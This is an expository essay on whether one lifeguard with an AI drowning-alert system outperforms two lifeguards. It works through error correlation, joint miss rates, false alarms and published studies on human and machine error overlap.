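# Combining human and machine watchers whose errors differ, with the case of lifeguards and drowning detection

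## The claim and the lifeguard's task

Some jobs consist largely of watching for something that almost never happens. A lifeguard watches a pool for a drowning, a radiologist reads mammograms for the few that show cancer, and a baggage screener looks for a weapon among thousands of suitcases. People in these jobs sometimes miss what they are looking for, and the traditional safeguard is a second person. Another is image-recognition software that monitors the same scene as one human watcher and raises an alert when it detects something. Software that is worse at the job than a second person could still be the better choice if it fails on different occasions from the human watcher.

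For a swimming pool, the claim is that one lifeguard with an AI alert will miss fewer drownings than two lifeguards. The strong form assumes that human and model errors are uncorrelated, so when a lifeguard overlooks a particular swimmer, the camera system is no more likely than usual to overlook that swimmer too. The weaker form assumes only that human and model errors overlap less than two people's errors do. Under the weaker form, either pair could miss fewer drownings. For example, a camera system that overlooks half of all drownings can help less than a second lifeguard who overlooks one in five, even if the system's errors are very different from the first lifeguard's.

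Both forms of the claim have support in published work, though not about pools. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026), a paper about AI and laboratory safety, comes close to the strong form when it says that the errors of an advisory AI "remain largely uncorrelated with human attentional failures". The Max Planck Society, in *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, attributes the success of mixed groups to "systematically different errors". This is closer to the weaker form, because errors can differ in kind and still occur together on the hardest cases.

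Two papers give reasons to be wary of assuming independence. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a paper on combining human and machine judgments, notes that a majority vote improves accuracy when each voter does better than chance and the voters' errors are not highly correlated, but that real decision makers are often not independent. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that professional radiologists treated their own information and an AI's predictions as statistically independent, and identified this as one of the mistakes that kept the radiologists from benefiting from the AI.

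### The lifeguard's job

A lifeguard on duty is responsible for a zone, a defined stretch of water, and scans it repeatedly by eye. Many training bodies have taught the 10:20 rule, which says a lifeguard should scan the whole zone within ten seconds and be able to reach its farthest point within twenty. A watch can last an hour, which means 360 scans at that pace. Smith, Obine and colleagues (2025) found no peer-reviewed study supporting the rule, so they tested its first half in *An Investigation of the 10:20 Protection Rule for Detecting Aquatic Hazards*. They tracked the eyes of 25 working lifeguards watching two half-hour films of a pool with about 35 people in it, on a screen wide enough to make them turn their heads. They told the lifeguards to scan every ten seconds during one film and let them scan as they liked during the other.

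None of them kept up the ten-second scan throughout. Their gaze settled in all three broad areas of the pool during 42% of the ten-second periods with instruction and 37% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gaze is an imperfect measure, because people also notice things at the edge of vision, but some part of the zone regularly goes more than ten seconds without a direct look.

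A lifeguard may work an entire career without a drowning. Schwebel, Jones and colleagues (2010), in *Lifeguards*, describe mostly young, fairly inexperienced and poorly paid staff who spend long hours, often in hot weather, watching for this very rare event. They cite an observational study in which lifeguards attended to their assigned area 91% of the time, which leaves more than five minutes of inattention in every hour. Detection also falls as a person goes on watching for rare events, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Sharpe, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *An expert-novice comparison of lifeguard specific vigilance performance*, point to laboratory tasks in which the fall appeared within eight or ten minutes, whereas a lifeguard may watch for sixty minutes without a break.

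Once a drowning begins, there is little time to respond. For decades the usual figure was 20 to 60 seconds of struggle at the surface, from the lifeguard Frank Pia's observations of 13 people at Orchard Beach in New York. The best recent evidence comes from *The Visible Behaviour of Drowning Persons* (Carballo-Fazanes and Bierens, 2020), in which experts timed the events in 23 videos of 24 people, most of them in pools. The paper uses "drowning" in its everyday sense, which includes people who are in trouble but still breathing.

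Rescuers reached nineteen of the 24 before they lost consciousness, at a median of 15 seconds after the trouble began. The other five appeared unconscious by the end. For four of these five, the observers could time the visible struggle on video until it stopped by itself, and it lasted a median of 94.5 seconds (range 76 to 96). In three cases the observers could time the interval from the start of the incident to the final disappearance under water, which ranged from 6 to 95 seconds. Carballo-Fazanes and Bierens conclude that a watcher has at most two minutes to recognise a drowning. They also describe five people who went under immediately on entering the water and showed no visible behaviour.

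Nobody in any of the videos waved for help or showed signs of trying to shout. When lifeguards made the rescue, they did so within 30 seconds, which is encouraging but is weak evidence of how often lifeguards succeed. The researchers used publicly available footage, 71% of it from security cameras, and chose clips that were complete and clear. A lifeguard was present in only a third of the cases. The durations are useful, but the longest ones are based on three or four people.

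In *The experience of drowning*, a review that concentrates on cold water, Tipton and Montgomery (2021) estimate that a submerged person loses consciousness after about 75 seconds on average. Brain injury and death come later, and several of the studies they review associate less than five to ten minutes under water with a better outcome. So a lifeguard who overlooks the struggle can still save the swimmer if someone notices the body below the surface.

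Whether a lifeguard sees a struggle therefore depends a good deal on luck. A lifeguard who really did sweep the zone every ten seconds would look at a 94-second struggle about nine times, but a six-second one could begin and end between two sweeps. Once the struggle ends, the lifeguard has to spot a still shape on the pool floor, which is a different visual task from spotting someone thrashing at the surface, and then needs up to twenty seconds to reach the swimmer.

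### Misses, false alarms and error profiles

A *miss* is a real event that a watcher does not report in time. The definition needs a deadline because someone eventually notices nearly every drowning in a pool. A lifeguard who spots a child on the bottom after four minutes has, for practical purposes, missed the drowning. Researchers who study lifeguards therefore set a cut-off. In the simulation that Sharpe and colleagues built, animated swimmers sank over 10, 30 or 90 seconds, stayed under for ten seconds and then resurfaced. Participants had to respond before the swimmer resurfaced.

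The *hit rate* is the share of real events that a watcher reports in time, and the miss rate is the remainder. Each hour-long session of that simulation contained eleven drownings, so a participant who caught eight would have a hit rate of 73% and a miss rate of 27%.

A *false alarm* is a report of an event that is not happening, as when a lifeguard dives in after a boy who was practising holding his breath. This wastes effort, and Sharpe and colleagues point out that a lifeguard who fixes on one swimmer in apparent distress may also miss a real victim elsewhere. Hits and false alarms have to be considered together, since a lifeguard who blew the whistle at every odd movement could have a perfect hit rate but would also raise many false alarms. Psychologists do this with signal detection theory, which Hunsucker and Davison brought to lifeguarding in *How Lifeguards Overlook a Victim* (2008).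 The same trade-off applies to a camera system, whose designers must choose how suspicious a movement has to be before it triggers an alert.

Two watchers with the same hit rate may miss different swimmers. A watcher's *error profile* is the pattern of cases on which it fails. One lifeguard might lose track of the deep end when the shallow end is noisy, while another might watch the deep end well but overlook toddlers near the steps. Some of these patterns are common to many people. In *The effect of lifeguard experience upon the detection of drowning victims*, an experiment with filmed swimmers, participants responded less often to passive drownings, in which the swimmer sinks without struggling or waving, than to active ones. When they did respond to a passive drowning, they were quicker than with active ones.

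*Error correlation* measures how much two watchers tend to fail on the same cases. It is 0 if their failures are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Suppose two lifeguards each miss 20 drownings in 100. With a correlation of 0, they would both miss about 4 of the 100. With a correlation of 1, they would both miss the same 20, so the second lifeguard would add nothing. The share of drownings that both miss is the *joint miss rate*. The correlation rises when both lifeguards face the same glare, when a large inflatable blocks the view from both chairs, or when training has taught both to look for waving arms.

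The last of these terms is *complementarity*, which means that a person and a model together do better than the better of the two alone. If a lifeguard catches 80% of drownings, a camera system catches 70%, and the lifeguard working with the system catches 86%, the combination is complementary. At 78% it would not be, even though it would beat the camera alone. Some researchers instead compare mixed pairs with pairs of people or pairs of models. The claim about lifeguards needs this tougher comparison, because a complementary combination that catches 86% would still catch fewer drownings than two lifeguards who catch 90%.

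### Two lifeguards, or one with an alert

Two lifeguards may both watch the same water, or they may each take half the pool. If they watch the same water, a swimmer in trouble goes unnoticed only if both miss them, so the relevant measure is the joint miss rate. If they split the pool, a swimmer drowning at the shallow end has one watcher, and if that watcher misses them, the lifeguard at the deep end will notice only by chance. Splitting gives each lifeguard a smaller zone with fewer swimmers, which should raise each one's hit rate. The idea of a zone suggests splitting, so a pool with two lifeguards on duty does not necessarily have two people watching any given swimmer.

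This affects what the AI alert has to beat. If the two lifeguards had overlapping views, the camera system has to do better than a second person checking the same swimmers, but if they divided the pool between them, it has to make up for the remaining lifeguard having twice as much water to scan. Arguments for the claim tend to assume overlapping views, and evidence from that arrangement does not transfer directly to a divided pool that has halved its staff.

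When one lifeguard works with an alert system, the machine's detections help a swimmer only if the lifeguard acts on them. *康文署擬推AI防遇溺系統* (2026), from Hong Kong's Information Services Department, describes such a system planned for the city's public pools, which sounds an alarm and shows a warning on a display when it detects a suspected drowning. The lifeguard then has to look, decide whether the alarm is real, and go. A swimmer can still come to harm after the camera detects the drowning if the lifeguard has heard too many false alarms that week and assumes this is another. Two lifeguards watching the same water are less exposed to this problem because either can jump in without persuading the other.

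Some installations put another person between the detection system and the lifeguard. El Periódico, in *Unas cámaras con IA vigilan cuatro playas y una piscina en Catalunya* (2026), reports on a system that sends alerts first to technicians in a control centre, who filter them by hand and pass the serious ones to lifeguards on the spot. The system's director, Oriol Canals, acknowledges "many false positives" and says that the filtering keeps them from affecting the lifeguards. But the filtering also takes up some of the time available to respond, and it means that a technician, as well as a lifeguard, can dismiss a real drowning. The beaches the system covers had no drownings in the 2026 season, so there is no hit rate to report.

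Operators generally present these systems as an addition to their staff. The YMCA of Middle Tennessee is installing cameras above and below the water at its indoor pools, and Williamson Source's *YMCA Announces Safety, Drowning Detection Tool for Indoor Pools* quotes one of its executives saying that the tool is "not designed to replace" lifeguards. Adding an alert to an unchanged team is much easier to defend than the claim at issue, in which the alert replaces the second lifeguard.

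### The argument from laboratory safety

Radpour gives the fullest recent version of the reasoning behind the claim, in an argument about laboratories. Radpour was responding to LabSafety Bench, a set of tests that Yujun Zhou and colleagues used to measure how well AI models recognise laboratory hazards. No model exceeded 70% accuracy in identifying hazards, and Zhou and colleagues judged current models unsafe for use in laboratories. Radpour objects that this treats the model as a "single channel", a lone decision-maker whose every error becomes an accident, when in practice a researcher is also in the room.

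Radpour argues that researchers overlook hazards because they are tired, concentrating on something else, or so used to uneventful work that a risky shortcut has come to seem normal. A language model has none of these weaknesses, so it should overlook different hazards, and an accident can happen only if both overlook the same one. Radpour illustrates this with the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, which represents safety as a stack of slices whose holes rarely line up.

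Radpour gives an example in which the researcher identifies 80% of hazards and the model 70%. Multiplying their miss rates of 20% and 30% gives a joint miss rate of 6%. For a tired researcher on a night shift who notices only half the hazards, the same model lowers the miss rate from 50% to 15%. On this reasoning, a model that fails the 70% test can be well worth having, and this is a valid criticism of judging a safety tool solely by its accuracy when it works alone.

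The percentages, however, are assumptions. Multiplying miss rates is valid only if the errors are uncorrelated, and Radpour does not measure whether they are. The argument is weak where it infers that errors with different causes will occur in different cases. A tired lifeguard may overlook a swimmer, and a camera system may miss one through poor image processing, but a child hidden beneath a raft is hard for both to see. Radpour does recognise that errors become correlated when people defer uncritically to an AI, and calls this the most dangerous situation, but gives no data to support the claim that advisory systems avoid it.

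Radpour also omits from the calculation how often people act on the model's warnings, and treats false alarms as "operational friction" without quantifying them. That may be tolerable in a laboratory, where a researcher can usually stop and reread a warning, but it is harder to accept at a poolside, where checking a false alarm takes the lifeguard's eyes off everyone else. The paper does call for future benchmarks to measure joint detection, error correlation and people's willingness to act on warnings.

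Radpour does not compare the model with a second person either, and the paper's own arithmetic poses a problem for the claim about lifeguards. If errors are uncorrelated, two alert people who each catch 80% would jointly miss 4%, while one such person and the model would miss 6%. Two tired people who each catch half would jointly miss 25%, while one of them and the model would miss 15%. So when lifeguards are alert, the case for replacing the second one with the model depends on two people's errors overlapping a good deal more than a person's and a machine's do.

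## How often two watchers miss the same event

Radpour's multiplication of miss rates needs a correction when the watchers' errors overlap, and a short formula supplies it.

Take a long list of drownings and give each watcher a score of 1 for every drowning missed and 0 for every drowning caught. A watcher's average score is then that watcher's miss rate, m₁ for one and m₂ for the other. Now multiply the two scores for each drowning. The product is 1 only when both watchers missed it, so the average product is the joint miss rate, J. The difference between J and m₁m₂ is the covariance, which measures how far the two sets of scores rise and fall together. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of each set gives the correlation, r. For scores of 0 and 1 the standard deviation is √(m(1−m)), so

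J = m₁m₂ + r·√(m₁(1−m₁)·m₂(1−m₂))

The first term is Radpour's multiplication, and the second corrects for overlap. The correction matters most when both watchers are good. Two lifeguards who each miss 5% of drownings would both miss the same 0.25% if r were 0, but about 0.73% if r were 0.1.

In Radpour's laboratory example, the joint miss rate of the researcher and the model would rise from 6% to nearly 10% if the correlation between their errors were 0.2. Two researchers who each miss 20% would also jointly miss 6% if the correlation between their errors were 0.125. A model with uncorrelated errors is therefore a better partner than a second researcher when the correlation between the two researchers' errors exceeds 0.125. If the correlation between the model's errors and the researcher's is 0.1, that threshold rises to about 0.24.

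### A worked example

Suppose that two lifeguards, Ana and Ben, each miss 40% of drownings, and that the correlation between their errors is 0.5. (These figures are invented to make the arithmetic easy.) The first term of the formula is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the second is 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12. The sum is 0.28, so Ana and Ben both miss the same 28% of drownings.

If a camera system replaces Ben, and it misses 50% of drownings but its errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with Ana's, the first term rises to 0.20, the second falls to about 0.02, and the joint miss rate is about 22%. Although the system alone misses more drownings than Ben, Ana and the system together miss fewer than Ana and Ben together.

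A partner helps Ana only with the drownings she misses, which are 40 in every 100. Ben catches 12 of those 40 and the system catches about 18. Ben catches 60 drownings in 100 overall, but Ana also catches 48 of them.

The system could miss about 64% of drownings and still match Ben as a partner for Ana. That limit depends on both the correlation between the system's and Ana's errors and the correlation between Ana's and Ben's. If the first were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the system could miss at most 58%, and at 0.3 at most 52%. If the first stayed at 0.1 but the second were 0.2 instead of 0.5, Ana and Ben would jointly miss about 21%, and the system could miss at most about 46%. Anyone making the claim therefore needs measurements of both correlations, because the three miss rates alone do not determine the answer.

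### Why watchers who never communicate fail together

Two lifeguards who sit in separate chairs and never confer will still make correlated errors if some drownings are harder to see than others. This could explain a correlation as high as 0.5.

Suppose that half of all drownings are easy to spot, such as an adult struggling in open water, and half are hard, such as a child sinking silently in a crowd. Ana and Ben each miss 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, or 40% overall. Suppose also that whether Ana misses a particular drowning has no influence on whether Ben does. They then both miss 1% of the easy drownings and 49% of the hard ones. That is 25% of all drownings, compared with the 16% given by multiplying their overall miss rates.

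When Ana misses a drowning, it was probably a hard one to spot. Of the 40 drownings in 100 that she misses, 35 are hard, so Ben's chance of missing one of these 40 is 62.5%, well above his usual 40%. This gives an error correlation of 0.375. If each of them missed 5% of easy drownings and 75% of hard ones, they would both miss the same 28% of drownings, as in the worked example, and the correlation would be 0.5 even if they had never met.

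This explanation comes from engineering. By the 1980s, designers of critical systems such as flight controls were commissioning several versions of the same program from separate programmers to protect against programming mistakes, hoping that programs written independently would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this does not follow. For each input, they considered the proportion of programmers whose programs would fail on it. They proved that the programs fail independently only if this proportion is the same for every input that can occur in use. Otherwise the chance that two programs both fail is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of that proportion across inputs. In Ana and Ben's case the square is 16%, the variance is 9%, and the sum is the 25% above.

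When failures are rare, the variance can easily exceed the square. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example of a system in which either of two programs can order a shutdown, as either of two lifeguards can start a rescue. All failures occur in the hardest 1% of situations, and an average program fails 0.58% of the time. If the programs failed independently, both would fail about 0.003% of the time, but the correct figure is 0.37%, about 110 times higher.

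Difficulty can also come from the conditions rather than the event itself. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, describes a model by Hughes of two identical emergency pumps, only one of which has to start. If one fails, conditions are probably hard on pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. Glare from low sun could affect two lifeguards in the same way. If both miss far more drownings in glare than under cloud, their errors over the whole day are correlated, even if the drownings themselves are equally hard to spot.

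### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Variation in difficulty might still be too small to matter in practice. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a small anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests. They used a different set of tests for each program so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

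They then ran the 27 accepted programs on a million further tests. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many. On two tests, eight of the 27 failed at once.

Programs from Virginia and California often failed on the same inputs, so the coincidences did not come from students having sat in the same lectures. Some shared failures came from the same gap in knowledge. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student allowed for only one of these angles. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

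Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that testing may find the unusual faults and leave the common ones. Something similar might happen with lifeguards if training corrected each recruit's own bad habits but left the mistakes that everyone makes, including the instructors. Such training would reduce each lifeguard's miss rate but raise the correlation between their misses.

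The experiment used versions of one short program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson caution that the result may not carry over to other applications. Littlewood and colleagues point out that, in the same data, groups of three programs that decided by majority vote were still about ten times as reliable on average as single programs. But some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs. Similarly, a pool that hires a second lifeguard gets a particular person, whose errors may overlap with the first one's far more than average.

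### A partner with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programmers came from the same population, so an input that was hard for one was hard for the others. Programmers who use different methods may find different inputs hard. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to this case and showed that two versions could in principle fail together less often than independent ones would. The extension replaces the variance in difficulty with the covariance between the two sets of difficulties. The covariance is positive if the same events are hard for both watchers, and negative if events that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other.

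Ana's ideal partner would be a camera system that misses 70% of the drownings that are easy for her to spot and 10% of the hard ones. An underwater system might have a profile a little like this if it recognised a still body on the pool floor better than a struggle at the surface. The ideal partner would miss 40% of drownings overall, the same as Ben, but it and Ana would together miss only 7%.

| Share of drownings missed | Easy half | Hard half | All |
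|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Ben | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Ana and Ben, both | 1% | 49% | 25% |
| System with the reverse profile | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Ana and the system, both | 7% | 7% | 7% |

An exact reversal is a best case. A system that missed 40% of each half would be uncorrelated with Ana, and they would jointly miss 16%. This is still much better than the 25% for Ana and Ben, so the claim about lifeguards can hold even if the machine isn't good exactly where people are bad, provided it has trouble with different drownings. Littlewood thinks that negative covariance is unlikely in practice, and he was writing about engineered components, which designers can deliberately make different. In a pool, cloudy water or a crowd between the victim and the side will make a drowning harder to detect for any watcher above the water, whether a lifeguard or a ceiling camera.

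The correlation between two watchers depends on the mix of events as well as on the watchers. If only a tenth of drownings were hard, the correlation between Ana and Ben would fall from 0.375 to about 0.24, even though neither had changed. If every drowning were hard, it would fall to 0, and they would jointly miss 49%. For a related reason, Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single coefficient could describe how programs fail together, since the chance of a shared failure varies from input to input. A correlation measured on short video clips or hospital scans may therefore be wrong for a pool, even if the people and the software perform equally well in both places.

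### The price in false alarms

A low joint miss rate helps swimmers only if either watcher can raise the alarm alone. Under that rule, every false alarm by either watcher is also a false alarm by the pair. If Ana wrongly reports a share f₁ of harmless incidents and her partner a share f₂, the pair's share is f₁ + f₂ minus the share that both report. For given f₁ and f₂, the pair therefore raises more false alarms when the watchers' errors differ. Two watchers who mistake different playful children for drowning ones raise two false alarms, rather than the one they would raise by mistaking the same child.

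Suppose a pool has 1,000 harmless incidents that look suspicious, such as people floating face down or holding their breath, for every real drowning. Ana and Ben each report 1% of these as drownings, the system from the worked example reports 5%, and all of these false alarms are uncorrelated. Ana alone would raise 10 false alarms per drowning, Ana and Ben together about 20, and Ana and the system about 60. Over 100 drownings, Ben would add about 990 false alarms and catch 12 drownings that Ana had missed, or roughly 80 false alarms per extra drowning caught. The system would add 4,950 and catch about 18, or roughly 280 per extra drowning caught.

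On these figures, the system still catches more drownings than Ben does. Whether it is the better choice depends on how much disruption the pool will accept for each extra catch, and on whether Ana keeps taking its alerts seriously. Different assumptions would give different ratios, but when real events are this rare, false alarms usually far outnumber them.

Requiring both watchers to agree before anyone acts would eliminate most false alarms, but a drowning would go unreported if either watcher missed it. Under this rule, Ana and the system would miss about 68% of drownings, compared with 40% for Ana alone.

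The false alarms also complicate any comparison of miss rates. A second watcher may reduce misses partly by making the pair more willing to act on weak signs of trouble, but a single lifeguard could also act on weaker signs. To separate this effect from a real gain in detection, a study would have to compare the two pairs at the same rate of false alarms.

Corbett and Munneke, in *It's not a tumor*, measured misses and false alarms in pairs of people. Students looked at each mammogram for half a second and rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were that it showed a tumour. They worked alone, and Corbett and Munneke later averaged their ratings in pairs. Averaging differs from letting either person raise the alarm, because one student's confident "no" can cancel another's hesitant "yes". On a measure that combines both kinds of error, the averaged ratings were better at detecting tumours than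 the better student in each pair.

When only 5% of the images showed a tumour, averaging two students' ratings produced fewer false alarms than the better student alone, but no fewer misses. In another task, students searched for a tool among everyday objects, and half the images contained one. There, the pairs missed fewer tools than the better student but raised more false alarms. Drownings are much rarer than tumours were in either version of the mammogram test, so the 5% result seems closer to a lifeguard's situation, although nobody at a pool averages two people's ratings.

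Corbett and Munneke also tested whether less similar people make better partners. They divided 16 students into eight pairs in every possible way, more than two million in all, and ranked the arrangements by how closely partners' answers had matched on separate tests with striped patterns. Arrangements of less similar partners were better at finding tools in three of the four comparisons. The reported correlations are almost perfect, stronger than −0.9, but they come from averaging hundreds of arrangements of the same 16 people at a time, so they are of little use for estimating how much a manager would gain by choosing one partner over another.

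### Why the more accurate partner may help less

Ben has a higher hit rate than the system, 60% to 50%, but he would catch 30% of the events Ana misses, while the system would catch about 44%. Ana's employer would do better to compare the candidates on this second figure. Measuring it requires testing Ana and the candidates on the same events, because it can't be calculated from separate accuracy figures, however precise.

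In Knight and Leveson's data, one of the California programs failed on 97 of the million tests. A Virginia program that failed 323 times failed on 94 of the same 97, so it would have been almost useless as a backup. Another Virginia program failed 1,149 times but on none of the 97, so it would have been a much better backup despite being less reliable. These are extreme cases from a table of 162 pairs, and a more accurate partner generally does help more, other things being equal. But the programs' separate failure rates gave no indication of which pairs would fail on the same tests.

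Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, show that overall accuracy is also not enough when a person uses a model's advice to reach a single decision. They measure errors as "loss", a penalty where lower is better. In their example, two kinds of case, A and B, are equally common. The person's average loss is 0.75 and the algorithm's is 0.5. The person gives the algorithm three quarters of the weight in A cases and one quarter in B cases.

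In one scenario, the person's losses are 1 in A cases and 0.5 in B cases, and the algorithm's are 0.35 and 0.65. The combined loss is 0.53, worse than the algorithm's alone. In another, the person's losses are 1.15 and 0.35, and the algorithm's are 0.2 and 0.8. The averages and weights are the same, but the person's and the algorithm's strengths differ more, so the combined loss falls to 0.45, lower than either's alone.

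How much the person relies on the algorithm in each kind of case matters as much as the errors do. Donahue and colleagues also reverse the person's judgement in the first scenario, so that the person mostly ignores the algorithm in A cases, where it is better, and mostly follows it in B cases, where it is worse. The combined loss rises to 0.79, which is higher than the person's loss without the algorithm. A lifeguard who ignored the system's correct alerts and dived in for its false ones would be making the same mistake.

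## Whether people and models err on different cases

To choose between Ben and the camera system, Ana's employer needs to know how much her errors overlap with Ben's and with the system's. Researchers have measured overlap between people, and between people and models, on a few other tasks, mostly in image recognition, by giving people and models the same items and recording which ones each got wrong. The overlap varies considerably between tasks, and some of the best-known measurements come from models much weaker than today's.

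### Noisy photographs

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, compared pairs made up of a person and a classifier with pairs of people. They took 1,200 photographs in 16 categories, such as chairs, boats and bears, and distorted each one at four levels of noise to make 4,800 images. Each of 145 people classified 200 images and rated their confidence in every answer as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers sorted the same images. Steyvers and colleagues retrained each classifier on noisy images for different lengths of time, so that some versions did worse than the people and others did better.

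Some images were hard only for people or only for classifiers. In one group of examples, at most one of six people was right, while at least four of the five classifiers were. In another, all six people answered correctly and with high confidence, while at most one classifier was right. Steyvers and colleagues picked these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how common such images are.

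To measure the overlap across all the images, Steyvers and colleagues built a statistical model of how people and classifiers choose their answers. In the model, each watcher, whether a person or a classifier, has a hidden score for each of the 16 categories when looking at an image. The right category tends to have the highest score, but random noise shifts every score up or down, and the watcher usually picks the category that ends up with the highest score. The *latent correlation* is the correlation between two watchers' noise. It is high if a boat that looks oddly like a car to one of them also looks like a car to the other. A classifier outputs its scores directly, but the researchers had to infer a person's scores from their answers and confidence ratings.

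The latent correlation was about 0.4 for a person and a classifier, about 0.7 for two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two classifiers. These are correlations between scores, so they can't go straight into the formula for joint misses, which needs correlations between failures. If a watcher fails whenever a score drops below some cut-off, failures correlate less strongly than scores do. For two watchers who each fail half the time, and whose scores follow a normal distribution, a score correlation of 0.7 gives an error correlation of about 0.49, and 0.4 gives about 0.26, so the gap between mixed pairs and pairs of the same kind is still large enough to matter.

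### How good the model has to be

Steyvers and colleagues set a demanding test for complementarity, in which a mixed pair has to beat both a pair of people and a pair of classifiers. They also worked out when this happens. Let s be a watcher's strength, meaning how far the right category's score stands out from the others on average, in units of the noise. Let ρ be the latent correlation between two watchers. The accuracy of a pair then depends on a single number, and the pair with the higher number is more accurate. For two people it is

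s_H·√(2/(1+ρ_HH))

and for a person and a model it is

√((s_H² + s_M² − 2ρ_HM·s_H·s_M)/(1−ρ_HM²))

The limit for two models has the same form as the limit for two people. Steyvers and colleagues illustrate the condition with correlations of 0.33 for a mixed pair, 0.62 for two people and 0.71 for two classifiers. At those values, the model needs at least 79% of the person's strength to be a better partner than a second person. Above about 1.4 times the person's strength, two models do better than a mixed pair. Only the lower limit matters for a pool choosing between a camera system and a second lifeguard. That limit would still be 48% if the errors of person and model were uncorrelated.

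A person paired with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, did not always beat two people, which Steyvers and colleagues attributed to AlexNet's low accuracy. Across 320 comparisons with different classifiers, noise levels and amounts of retraining, mixed pairs beat both pairs of people and pairs of classifiers only in a fairly narrow range where the person and the classifier performed at similar levels. Within that range, a classifier less accurate than a person could still be a better partner than another person.

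These human-classifier pairs had two advantages that a lifeguard with an alert may lack. Software combined the two answers, so nobody had to be persuaded to trust the classifier, and the software used the classifier's score for every category. On the noisiest images, the pairs averaged 74.8% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 70.1% without the classifier's scores, and to 63.6% without either side's confidence or any correction for typical mistakes. An alarm that either sounds or stays silent carries about as little information as the classifier's answer in that last case.

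### Correcting for chance agreement

A simpler measure of overlap needs only a record of who was right on which item. Such a record can mislead, because accurate watchers agree most of the time whatever their errors look like. Two watchers who are each right 95% of the time will have the same result, both right or both wrong, on 90.5% of items even if their errors are unrelated. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called *error consistency*, which subtracts this chance agreement:

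κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

For watchers with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the agreement expected by chance is p₁p₂ + (1−p₁)(1−p₂). A κ of 0 means that the watchers agree no more than chance predicts, and a κ of 1 means that they always succeed and fail together. Suppose again that Ana and Ben each catch 60% of drownings and both miss the same 25%. They both catch 45%, so their results agree on 70% of drownings. Chance predicts 52%, so κ is (0.70 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.375. When two watchers are equally accurate, as here, κ always equals the error correlation. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) showed that κ can then also be interpreted as a rate of copying. Ana and Ben's results look as if Ben had copied Ana's result on 37.5% of the drownings and watched the rest independently.

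Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 image classifiers with ten people on altered pictures, each shown to the people for a fifth of a second. The pictures included line drawings, black silhouettes, and images with the shape of one object and the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. On the line drawings and the mixed-texture pictures, error consistency between people and classifiers was close to zero, meaning that they erred on the same pictures about as often as chance would predict. People were consistent with one another well beyond chance, and the classifiers even more so.

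The low κ is weaker support for the claim about lifeguards than it looks, because κ is limited when one watcher is much more accurate than the other. In the silhouette test, people were right 75% of the time on average and classifiers 54%. Even if the classifiers had failed on every silhouette that people failed on, κ could not have exceeded about 0.56. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes part of the low consistency in the 2020 results to such differences in accuracy. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a model's κ with people necessarily approaches 0 as its accuracy approaches 100%. A nearly perfect camera system would be an excellent partner for Ana, but its low κ would not show whether the drownings hardest for it were also hardest for her.

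Klein and colleagues add that κ is noisy. Even with 400 test images, the uncertainty interval around one value is about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the gap an earlier study reported between people and machines. When they reanalysed published results accounting for this uncertainty, the difference between people and machines held up, but many of the differences between vision models did not.

### Newer vision models

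More recent work still finds differences, though smaller ones. In *LAION-C* (2025), a test of modern vision models on images unlike their training data, error consistency with people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that people and models made consistently different mistakes even when the model was more accurate overall. Combining a person's answers with a model's by a simple method worked better than people alone, the model alone or two models together, but the paper does not list a pair of people among the alternatives it beat.

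*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 80 of the silhouettes from the earlier experiments and compared them with the same ten people. Error consistency between pairs of people averaged 0.489, with individual pairs ranging from 0.15 to 0.81. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, and 30 of these had lower error consistency with people than people had with one another, with a median of about 0.38. The other four matched or exceeded the human figure, and the highest values lay between 0.54 and 0.59. Athreya and Malladi treat this as parity because the uncertainty around the leading model's score includes 0.489.

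For the typical model in this group, the difference in overlap gives a modest advantage. Two watchers who each misidentify 28% of silhouettes, as the people did, would both fail on about 18% of them at a consistency of 0.49 and about 16% at 0.38. The models would do better than this as partners because they were more accurate than the people, but that extra gain doesn't come from having different weaknesses. The four models that fail most like people would offer only the advantage in accuracy.

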